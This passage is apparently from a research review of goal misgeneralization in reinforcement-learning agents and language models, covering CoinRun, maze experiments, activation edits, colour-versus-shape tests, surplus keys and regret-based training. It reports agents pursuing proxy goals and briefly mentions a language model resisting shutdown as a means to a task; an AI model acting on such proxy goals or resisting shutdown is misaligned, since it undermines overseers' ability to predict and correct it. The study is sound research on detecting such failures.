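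The critic's mistakes would matter more if training continued, since they would affect what the actor learned, or if the system chose its moves by looking for high estimates from the critic. For a policy like this one, checking the critic can't replace watching the actor. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could go wrong even if the critic had learned to value everything correctly.

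### Does the network register the coin?

A policy that misses a coin might detect it but not pursue it, or might not detect it at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) encountered this question in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, which studied whether a CoinRun policy could ask for help in unfamiliar situations. When the policy's uncertainty about its next move triggered requests for help, it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level.

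Trinh and colleagues then trained a controller to choose, at each step, between the standard policy's move and that of an expert trained on randomly placed coins. One version of the controller took the screen image as input. It chose the expert's move 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other version took only the activity in the second-last layer of the standard policy's network. It chose the expert's move 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 per cent without, and it tended to do so near ledges, where many of the coins lay. They take this to suggest that the standard policy's internal state does not represent the coin.

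The evidence is indirect because the version of the controller that saw only the network's activity just had to find a strategy that worked. It did better than the expert playing alone by asking near ledges. Information about the coin could have been in that layer without the controller using it, or only in an earlier layer. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to use the network's activity to tell whether a coin is on the screen.

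The strongest reading of this result, that the network carried no trace of the coin, is also hard to reconcile with the gap in the invisible-coin experiment, because making the coin invisible could not then change what the policy did. The gap may be noise, or the two teams' networks may differ. jbkjr and Langosco had already found mixed evidence in the other team's published model. On ordinary levels, one feature of that network seemed to detect coins. Once the coins had moved, several features responded to them, and some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco called these results somewhat inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the interpretability tools they used, replied that the model came from an older version of CoinRun that looked slightly different, so the test screens were even less familiar to the model than they had realised.

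Decision trees are simpler policies whose rules one can read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes one trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Its rules were enough to solve that grid but evidently were not rules for finding the goal. A later policy solved grids with the goal and lava in random places. These results repeat the CoinRun pattern in another small environment, but they can't settle what the CoinRun networks represent.

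### A mirrored course

"Move right" is ambiguous. A policy might always press right, jumping when something is in the way, or it might try to get as far as possible from where it started. The character always starts on the left, so both goals lead to the same behavior on every level tested so far.

| Level | "Press right" | "Get far from the start" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end | Generally ran to the right-hand end |
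| End wall open | Walks through and carries on | Walks through and carries on | Walked through 114 times out of 114 |
| Mirrored course | Pushes against the wall behind it | Runs left | Not yet tried |

In a mirrored course, the character would start at the far right, with the coin and the end wall at the far left. This test is a proposal. None of the CoinRun studies above includes such a level, and apparently no one has published a result from one.

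A policy that stayed by the wall at the start might be pressing right, or its actions might have no consistent direction, so the tester should record both its button presses and its position. The policy may also have had little practice at running left, so the course should be flat and free of enemies. The tester could also run a policy trained on randomly placed coins through the same level. If that policy can't reach a coin on its left either, the level tests skill rather than goals.

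The result would also depend on whether the network has a memory. Langosco and colleagues' policies received only the current screen as input, so once the starting point was out of view, they had no direct information about their distance from it. At most, they could have moved away from whatever looked like the start of a level. Shah and colleagues' network had a memory, so "get far from the start" is a more plausible goal for their policies, and they would be better ones to test.

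## Which tests separated place, colour and shape in the maze agents?

In CoinRun, researchers moved the coin or opened the wall and checked whether the policy still behaved as it had in training. A maze allows a more direct comparison, because the tester can put rival candidate goals at the ends of different corridors and see which way the policy turns. Researchers have used mazes to compare a place with an object, and an object's colour with its shape.

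### The corner and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained policies on a maze game from the same collection as CoinRun. The policy moves a mouse through mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. In the standard game the cheese can be anywhere, but the researchers put it in the top-right corner of every training level, so "get the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" fitted training equally well. When they placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

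A further experiment varied how much the cheese moved during training. For each new policy, the cheese was placed at random within a square region at the top right, with sides ranging from 1 to 16 squares across policies. Policies trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner is a perfect proxy only when the region is a single square. With a 5 by 5 region, a mouse that walked to the corner square and waited there would usually miss the cheese, but the rule "go to the top-right region, then get the cheese" would still earn full reward. A similar rule was possible in CoinRun when Shah and colleagues spread the coin over the last 20 per cent of the level, yet their policies learned to collect coins everywhere. In the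 largest mazes, a 5 by 5 region also covers a fifth of the grid's width, but this was not enough to produce the same result. The two games differ in many other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the amount of variety in training doesn't predict how far the intended goal will generalise.

### What predicted the mouse's choice

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the policy with the 5 by 5 region much more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). On new levels, the policy sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and occasionally to neither.

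Mini and colleagues began with 10,000 random mazes. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. A maze with the cheese on the route to the corner does not distinguish the two goals, so they kept only mazes with a *decision square*, a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They also dropped mazes with the cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239.

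The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the test mazes, where the cheese always lay off the route to the corner. That rate is too high for a policy whose only goal is the corner and too low for a competent policy whose only goal is the cheese.

To find out what tipped the balance, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns measurements of a maze into a probability that the mouse will get the cheese. Three measurements proved reliable:

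- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The larger any of these was, the less likely the mouse was to get the cheese. On mazes not used to fit the formula, its predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, so the formula made more than a third fewer errors.

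Most of the improvement came from the cheese's distance from the corner. Removing that measurement lowered accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while removing either of the others left it just under 82 per cent.

The effect of straight-line distance from the fork differs from the other two, because a mouse that has to walk around walls gains nothing from cheese that merely looks close. Mini and colleagues took this effect as a sign that seeing nearby cheese triggers cheese-seeking, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other two. They repeated the analysis on 13 policies from Langosco and colleagues, with training regions from 3 to 15 squares wide and about 550 mazes for each policy. A longer walk and a greater distance from the corner were each associated with a lower chance of the mouse going to the cheese in all 13 policies, but a greater straight-line distance from the fork was in only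 nine. Mini and colleagues are also more cautious about this effect than about the effect of the length of the walk.

In the same analysis, policies with regions of 1 or 2 squares did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. Even the policy with a 15 by 15 region was less likely to get cheese that was further from the corner.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

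### Making two goals compete

The fork lets a tester measure how much weight the policy gives each goal. In a *trade-off test*, the tester puts two candidate goals on different branches, so that the policy has to move away from one to reach the other. The tester then varies the distance to each and keeps everything else the same. A policy that gives an object some weight should make a detour to reach it if the detour is short enough, and the distance at which it stops doing so shows how much weight the object has relative to its rival. If the policy gives the object no weight, it should not make even a very short detour.

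In an invented example, the cheese lies 2, 8 or 20 steps from the fork. At every distance, a policy that seeks only cheese takes it 95 per cent of the time, and a policy that seeks only the corner takes it by chance 5 per cent of the time. A policy that gives weight to both takes the cheese 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time as the distance grows. A tester who tested only the 2-step distance would mistake this last policy for a cheese-seeker, and one who tested only the 20-step distance would think it ignored cheese.

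Training makes later rewards count for less, but not by enough to give a policy whose only goal is cheese a reason to head for an empty corner instead. In Langosco and colleagues' set-up, each step shrinks the reward by only 0.1 per cent, so cheese 20 steps away is still worth about 9.8 points, while an empty corner is worth nothing.

As in CoinRun, the tester also has to rule out a lack of skill, since a policy that gets lost on long walks would reach distant cheese less often. A mouse that misses the cheese but walks straight to the corner can find its way through a maze, but it may have had little practice at walking away from the corner. The tester could check this with a second policy trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze.

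Mini and colleagues compare two mazes in which the straight-line distances are the same but the walk from the fork to the cheese is longer in one. The policy was far less likely to go for the cheese in the maze with the longer walk. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in a forum post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describe another pair. The mouse made a four-square detour to get the cheese in one maze but did not make even a two-square detour in the other, apparently because the cheese was further from the top right.

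These examples are hand-picked, and many things varied at once in the 5,239 random mazes. Together, the examples and the random mazes are good evidence that both the cheese and the corner influence the policy. They are weaker evidence that it has two separate goals, because a policy would make much the same choices if it followed a single rule of heading for the top right but turning aside for cheese that is close and not too far from the corner.

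Turner and colleagues think even two goals are too few. They expected to find one for the cheese and one for the corner, and at first dismissed mazes where the mouse did something else as exceptions. They later decided this was a mistake and that the policy's goals are richer. Whether tendencies that depend this much on the situation should count as goals is partly a question of definition.

### Editing the network's activations

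Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network for the source of these choices. The network turns the picture of the maze into layers of numbers, called *activations*, and the last layer gives the probability of each move. About halfway through, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Each grid, called a *channel*, works like a coarse map of the screen. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found, by eye, eleven channels whose high values followed it.

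They then checked whether the network uses these channels mainly for the cheese's location. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the eleven channels with values from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was not. So the channels carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, although the 11 per cent means they carry some other information too.

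The result was weaker when averaged over all the squares in 30 mazes. Replacing the eleven channels changed the move probabilities by 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26 per cent when it was in a random place. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. Turner and colleagues say they had expected a somewhat larger difference, and suggest that averaging over the whole maze may hide large changes at the few squares where the choice matters.

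Mini and colleagues wrote a false cheese location into the network by setting one of the 32,768 activations in one layer to a high value. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked better for spots near the route to the top right than for spots further from it.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the policy was to walk directly to each square. If the direct route to a square takes $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the right move $a_i$ at the $i$-th position $s_i$, the *normalized path probability* is

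$$P_{\text{path}} = \sqrt[t]{\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

This measure is a kind of average probability per step, which makes long and short routes comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing the single channel gave 0.647 and editing all eleven gave 0.695.

These figures are easy to misread as success rates. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the chance of walking it without a wrong move would be $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3 per cent, and at 0.695 it would be about 2.6 per cent. The mouse reaches the square more often than that because it can take a wrong step, turn back and still arrive. One member of the team guessed that in the largest mazes the edits would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time.

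Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has ways of tracking the cheese besides the eleven channels.

### A desire for cheese or a record of where it is?

Turner and colleagues described one of the edited channels as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter on their post asked why it couldn't instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief but need not change the agent's desire for cheese.

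The team replied that different channels seem to trigger slightly different computations, each of which encourages cheese-seeking under its own conditions, so a channel acts as a gate to one of them. They also said that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network draws the mouse towards a spot that normally contains cheese, so changing where the mouse believes the cheese is would be one way to change its motivation. They argued that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't individually look like motivation, and that a channel that encodes the cheese's position could be one of them. The commenter accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control an agent that makes complicated plans. The team agreed that it probably would not be practical for very advanced systems.

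The objection seems right about what the edits show. A mouse that wants cheese and wrongly believes it is at some spot would walk there, and so would a mouse with a new desire for that spot, so the edit can't be used to distinguish a false belief from a new desire.

Another of the team's experiments fits the belief reading better. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the policy much less likely to choose the cheese at the fork, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it had no effect. That makes sense if the vector encodes the presence of cheese, since the network already has that information when cheese is in the maze. If the vector encoded a desire for cheese, one would expect adding it to strengthen that desire. The vector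 from one maze worked in another only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so the vector seems to be tied to a location.

The edits still help diagnose the policy's goal because they show that the network detects the cheese and uses its location to choose moves. When the mouse walks past the cheese to the corner, it is therefore probably not because the network fails to detect cheese altogether, though it may detect distant cheese less well than cheese near the corner. In CoinRun, by contrast, it remained unclear whether the network detected the coin at all, and the critic's estimates did not match the actor's behaviour.

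### A yellow gem or a red line

The cheese is an object, while the corner is a place. Langosco and colleagues built a second maze test in which place could play no part. They trained a policy to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. They then replaced the line with two objects, also at random spots: a yellow gem, which matched the original line's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape.

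The policy went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 levels, not counting levels where the red line blocked the way to the gem. From this sample, the policy's true rate probably lies between 82 and 94 per cent. Langosco and colleagues described the policy's goal as reaching the yellow object, although they noted that other goals might also explain the behaviour in their experiments.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and found a flaw in it. The game draws a 512 by 512 pixel image and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the policy receives it. In the largest mazes, each square is then two or three pixels wide, and thin objects can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the red line was invisible to the policy in about half and the gem in only about 20 per cent. The policy can't have rejected the line in levels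 where the line was invisible.

To estimate how much of the 89 per cent this flaw could explain, suppose that the two objects vanish independently, that the policy takes the only visible object when there is just one, and that it finds either object equally often when it can see neither. A policy with no preference when it saw both would then reach the gem 65 per cent of the time. One that preferred lines would reach it 45 per cent of the time, and one that preferred yellow, 85 per cent. The reported rate fits only the last of these. The flaw made the test weaker than it looked, but the result still supports a preference for something about the gem.

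Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version of the game. Every maze was 5 by 5, so objects no longer vanished. The mazes had no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, because the original gem was a slightly different yellow from the line and the original red line had a few yellow pixels. Training a policy now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 policies and run them for more than 10 million episodes.

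The tests recorded which object each policy reached first and how many steps it took. Trained policies averaged about 4 steps and random movement about 96, so a high average was a sign of lost skill.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured a baseline rate with an invisible object, much as Langosco and colleagues had done in CoinRun. The mouse stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time on its way to a yellow line, so they counted a rate of 80 per cent as a full preference.

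### The colour nobody had listed

The first 100 policies were all trained the same way to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference.

Then Ramanauskas and Şimşek swapped the red line for a green one. If the policies were seeking yellow, this should have made no difference, since a green line isn't yellow either. But many policies now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some policies lost their skill, so their choices are weak evidence of what they were seeking.

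Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how a computer stores colour. The policy receives three separate pictures, one for red, one for green and one for blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green pictures and dark in the blue one. A policy that has to find a yellow line can therefore learn to look for a bright line in only the red picture or only the green one, and either method will work perfectly in training.

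These policies would behave differently in the tests. In the green picture, a green line looks exactly like the training line, and a red line on a black background is invisible. In the red picture it is the other way round. The gem is bright in both, but it has the wrong shape. Four goal hypotheses then give these predictions:

| Goal hypothesis | Red line or yellow gem? | Green line or yellow gem? |
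|---|---|---|
| "Get yellow things" | Yellow gem | Yellow gem |
| "Get lines of any colour" | Red line | Green line |
| "Get what looks most like the training line in the green picture" | Yellow gem | Green line |
| "Get what looks most like the training line in the red picture" | Red line | Yellow gem |

The original test, which used a red line, separates "yellow" from "line", the hypotheses people had named. It cannot separate "yellow" from the green-picture hypothesis, because both predict that the agent will go to the gem. Calculating the test's expected information would not have revealed this gap, because the calculation covers only the hypotheses on the list. The missing feature was easy to overlook because people see yellow as a single colour and cannot see the red and green pictures separately.

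The results with the green line hinted that something was missing from the list. If policies picked the red or the green picture by chance, about as many should have preferred the red line to the gem as preferred the green line to it, but far fewer preferred the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textured backgrounds caused this difference, because their colours make objects stand out more in some pictures than in others. They trained 100 new policies on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines were much more alike.

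Another test gave these policies a choice between a red line and a green line. Many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both pictures, and the rest split roughly evenly between the two colours. Those that preferred the red line lost some skill, which doesn't obviously follow from the colour account.

If the account is right, a policy that prefers the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because it barely detects the red line in either test. Across the 100 policies, the two preferences rose together, and the preference between the lines accounted for a little over half of the variance among policies in the original test ($R^2 = 0.56$).

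That leaves much unexplained, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit. One policy preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest it had learned to recognise both the line shape and the colour green, and gave more weight to the shape.

Another result went against the account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 policies to find a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red picture, so the policies had to rely on that picture. They should all have chosen a yellow line over a red gem, because the yellow line looks exactly like the training line in the red picture. Instead, about half pursued the line and half the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this. Perhaps some of the policies avoided yellow because the object they were trained to find never had a bright green signal. The same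 policies seemed to avoid green and blue lines in other tests, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek wonder whether they mistook those lines for walls.

So "visible in this colour channel" fits the behaviour better than "yellow" does, but the policies seem to combine colour with some information about shape, in proportions that vary from one policy to the next.

### What changes with the random seed

The policies in each batch of 100 were trained on the same game, with the same reward and learning method, and nearly all of them would have passed an ordinary test with a yellow line. Yet when tested with the green line and the yellow gem, a policy from one seed preferred the line and a policy from another preferred the gem. A tester who had trained only one policy could have reported either preference as the effect of this training.

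To look for rarer cases, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 policies to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in the red, green and blue channels, so the policies could learn the task in more ways. They tested every policy on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Two policies did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. One policy did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and strongly favoured purple lines. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while keeping its skill.

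Anyone who searches 512 policies with several outlier-detection tools will find something unusual, so the results call for some caution. Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one policy they found, with slightly circular colour preferences, as almost certainly a statistical accident. But a strong preference over 1,000 levels can't be due to chance in which levels were sampled. How common such policies are remains uncertain, because a single case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000.

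Such cases appear only when researchers train more policies, so testing one policy on more levels would not reveal them. If 1 policy in 512 has an unusual preference, a researcher who trains ten has about a 2 per cent chance of producing such a policy. For a 95 per cent chance, the researcher would need to train about 1,500, which would take roughly 1,000 hours on a graphics processor in the simplified maze and about 60,000 in the original.

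## Which tests separate an end from a means to it?

The maze tests worked because the candidate goals sent the mouse to different places. They would not work if one candidate goal were a step towards the other. Suppose an agent needs keys to open chests. Wherever the tester puts the keys and chests, a policy that aims only to open chests goes for a key first, and so does one that aims to collect keys for their own sake and opens chests along the way. A similar problem arises with a language model that resists shutdown, since staying on may be its goal or only a means to finishing a task.

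A policy pursues an *end* for its own sake and a *means* only because it leads to something else. A tester can tell them apart by checking whether the policy still pursues something after it stops being useful as a means. To create that situation, the tester can make the thing so plentiful that more of it adds nothing, remove the need for it, or make it harmful.

### Rats and a spoiled reward

Psychologists who study animal learning have long used a test of this kind, called *outcome devaluation*. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. For the first group, they paired the earned food, sucrose pellets, with an injection that made the rats ill (Balleine,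 Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Both groups could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because both groups had developed an aversion and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing now brought something unpleasant. They must have combined what they already knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Adams and Dickinson discussed the result in terms of whether a rat's learning about the lever includes the food it earns. The drop in pressing suggests that it does, because a rat that had merely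 learned to press whenever it saw the lever would have kept pressing.

Adams and Dickinson devalued the end and observed how this affected pursuit of the means. The tests on AI systems below mostly leave the end unchanged and make the means useless, but the prediction is the same.

### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues used a maze game called Keys and Chests, based on an idea by Matthew Barnett, to test how an agent behaves when the means to an end is plentiful. The agent picks up a key by walking over it. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward.

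Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and collecting them all made sense. In the test levels, there were twice as many keys as chests. In a hypothetical test level with ten keys and five chests, a policy whose only goal is to open chests needs five keys. A 20-step detour for a sixth key would gain nothing and, because later rewards count for slightly less, would reduce the value of the remaining reward by about 2 per cent.

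The trained agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's key collecting without a baseline rate for keys picked up by accident, which would make their account stronger. To measure that rate, a tester could make surplus keys invisible to an agent that already holds enough for every remaining chest, and count how many it still picks up. The tester could then compare this with the count when the surplus keys are visible. Langosco and colleagues do report a much lower reward than in training, but chests were also scarcer and harder to reach, which could explain the drop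 too.

A later version of the game supports their reading. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents mostly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, then tested them on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agents earned little from chests in the test but scored well on a proxy goal of collecting keys, so this was not a capability failure. The problem persisted until about 10 per cent of the training levels had surplus keys. In CoinRun, misplacing the coin in 2 per cent of training levels had been enough for a large improvement. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues also needed about 10 per cent in their maze with the cheese in the corner, where neither goal is a means to the other, so the higher figure may have little to do with means and ends.

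### Shields without monsters, questions without unknowns

Shah and colleagues built a game in which the means stops being needed partway through an episode. In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. It gets no points for collecting shields. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't rely on outrunning them.

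Some agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters almost always remained. "Collect shields while there are monsters" and "always prefer shields to apples" therefore led to much the same behaviour in training. The test episodes lasted 200 steps, and the agents often destroyed every monster early on. The agents trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

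Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced grids without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, they collected shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200 steps. They are a good comparison because they show how often a competent apple-collector picks up shields it doesn't need. The results are unlikely to come from one odd policy, because Shah and colleagues trained ten policies for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each.

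However, the agents' preference for shields was only partial. Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal in the middle of a range from "shields only when there are monsters" to "shields always".

Their other example of a needless means involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. They then tested Gopher on new expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 random prompts for each number of unknowns.

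According to Gopher's prompt, the computer gives the answer when it knows the values of all the variables. Gopher generally asked the right questions when there were one, two or three unknowns, but it still tended to ask a question when there were none. Given $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied "6", gave the answer 8. Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

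Gopher probably did not mistake the numbers for unknowns, because it would then have had reason to ask about the 2 as well. In the three sample dialogues without unknowns, it asked about one number and then answered. But it may only have been copying a pattern, since the computer's first reply in all ten examples was a question. Calling this a goal adds little unless that goal predicts something that copying does not.

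These results from 2022 show how the test works but provide little evidence about current models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which had to reach a goal square on a grid presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. It still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs when there was no door and the key was useless. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were wasted, but three-quarters of those went towards the key.

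In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It may have favoured that route for reasons unrelated to the key, so 50 per cent is not the best baseline. Arghal and colleagues ran the same layout without the key, and the share of those runs that took the same route would be a better one.

Arghal and colleagues did not train the model on these grids, so it can't have come to value keys by using them there. They suggest it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the prompt's instructions.

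### Following a partner at a loss

A means can also become harmful, as it did for the agent that followed an anti-expert from one coloured sphere to the next. Another team had built this agent to study whether agents can learn from one another, and Shah and colleagues later used it as an example of goal misgeneralization. Its partner in training could disappear partway through an episode, so the agent had to remember the order of the spheres as well as follow. Training also required the network to predict the partner's position, which didn't reward following but probably made it easier.

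In the tests, Shah and colleagues paired the agent with an expert, a bot that moved at random or the anti-expert, with 100 random seeds for each. The partner stayed for the whole episode, and each world was 32 metres square with five spheres. The agent kept following the anti-expert despite penalties that it could observe.

Harmful behavior is in one respect easier to interpret than needless behavior, because an agent can pick up a useless shield by accident but is very unlikely to visit sphere after sphere in the anti-expert's order that way. The result is strong evidence that the agent was following its partner, but it doesn't show why.

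### An end, a habit or an oversight?

An agent that keeps pursuing a means after it stops being useful may have come to value it as an end. It may instead have a *habit*, a response that a situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is now worth. Or it may not have detected the change.

Experiments on rats show that a second behaviour can reveal whether an animal has registered a change in the food's value when its lever pressing does not. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets ate fewer of them but pressed the lever as much as other rats while it delivered nothing. They pressed less only when pressing produced pellets again. Since they were already eating less, they had registered the change, so their pressing was most likely a habit. The rats in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* also kept pressing, but they went less often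 to the place where the food arrived, which showed that they too had registered the change.

Balleine and colleagues found a case in which persistence had a different cause. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose solution. After the sucrose was paired with illness, the rats performed the second action less often but the first just as often. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test performed the first action less often too. So the first action had not become an end or a fixed habit. The rats apparently needed to experience how unpleasant the sucrose had become before they reduced the first action.

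Tests on trained networks differ from these experiments because the network has usually stopped learning. It can respond to new penalties only if it learned to do so in training. An agent that keeps learning may eventually change its behavior. Shah and colleagues trained an agent without interruption to chop trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. The agent became so good at chopping that it cleared nearly all of them, and it got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave the last few standing. That change doesn't show whether chopping fast had been an end or a habit, since further training can change either.

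Two further tests would help with the agent that followed the anti-expert. In one, the agent is alone and has to find the right order by trial and error. In the other, an expert shows the agent the right order, then stands still behind a low barrier. The agent can see the expert but has to walk away from it to get around the barrier. Since the agent no longer needs the expert, it has a reason to go to it only if it values being with its partner.

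| Explanation | Alone, after visiting wrong spheres | Order known, partner behind a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Following is an end | Tries another order | Walks round the barrier to the partner |
| Habit of moving towards a visible partner | Tries another order | Heads for the partner and gets stuck at the barrier |
| The agent does not register penalties | Repeats its mistakes | Ignores the partner and visits the spheres |

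Both tests need a check on skill. An agent that responds to penalties but can't find the order alone would look as if it had not registered them. In the barrier test, the tester could put a sphere where the partner stood. If the agent walks round the barrier to reach the sphere but gets stuck when heading for the partner, a lack of skill doesn't explain the failure.

The agent might also try another order when alone and ignore the partner behind the barrier, which doesn't match any row in the table. This would suggest that it follows partners as a means and responds to penalties only when it has no partner to copy. That would make sense, because its partners in training were never wrong.

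## How can revealing inputs be found when nobody has guessed the proxy?

Most of the tests so far began with a guess about the proxy. But nobody had guessed that some maze agents might be looking for a bright line in the green picture. That possibility emerged only because changing the colour gave an odd result.

A tester can also search for revealing inputs without first guessing the proxy, though each method relies on some other assumption. The tester can look for levels on which the policy scores far below the best possible score, inputs on which equally successful models give different outputs, or environments in which one more episode would give the most information about the goal.

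### Searching for regret

A policy that pursues a proxy will earn little under the true goal on some levels, so a tester could simply look for low scores. But this mostly turns up impossible levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it with an adversary, a program that picks levels to make the policy do badly. In their maze with the cheese in the corner, the mouse had no way to reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the levels that the adversary collected. *Regret* avoids this problem by comparing the policy with the best that any policy could do on the same level:

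$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

If walls cut off the cheese, both terms are zero, so the regret is zero. In the earlier example, where the cheese and the corner are in opposite directions, a mouse that stays in the corner has a regret of 0.91.

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return on a fixed distribution of levels. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret,

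$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret over a distribution of levels $\Lambda$. The adversary chooses $\Lambda$, and can choose a different one for each policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of training. For the first, suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is C-distinguishing, meaning that some optimal way of pursuing the proxy costs more than $C$ there. The other training levels do not distinguish the goals. After training, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises to $\beta$. Training is never perfect, so it may return any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy optimally after training and has

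$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

Suppose 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is also 1 per cent, so $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other 99 per cent of levels. On the distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, so its average loss is at most 0.01 and training may accept it. If every later level is distinguishing with $C = 0.9$, the same policy can lose more than 0.9 on average. The theorem shows that ordinary training can return such a policy, but not how likely that is.

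The second theorem says that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret, then

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \varepsilon.$$

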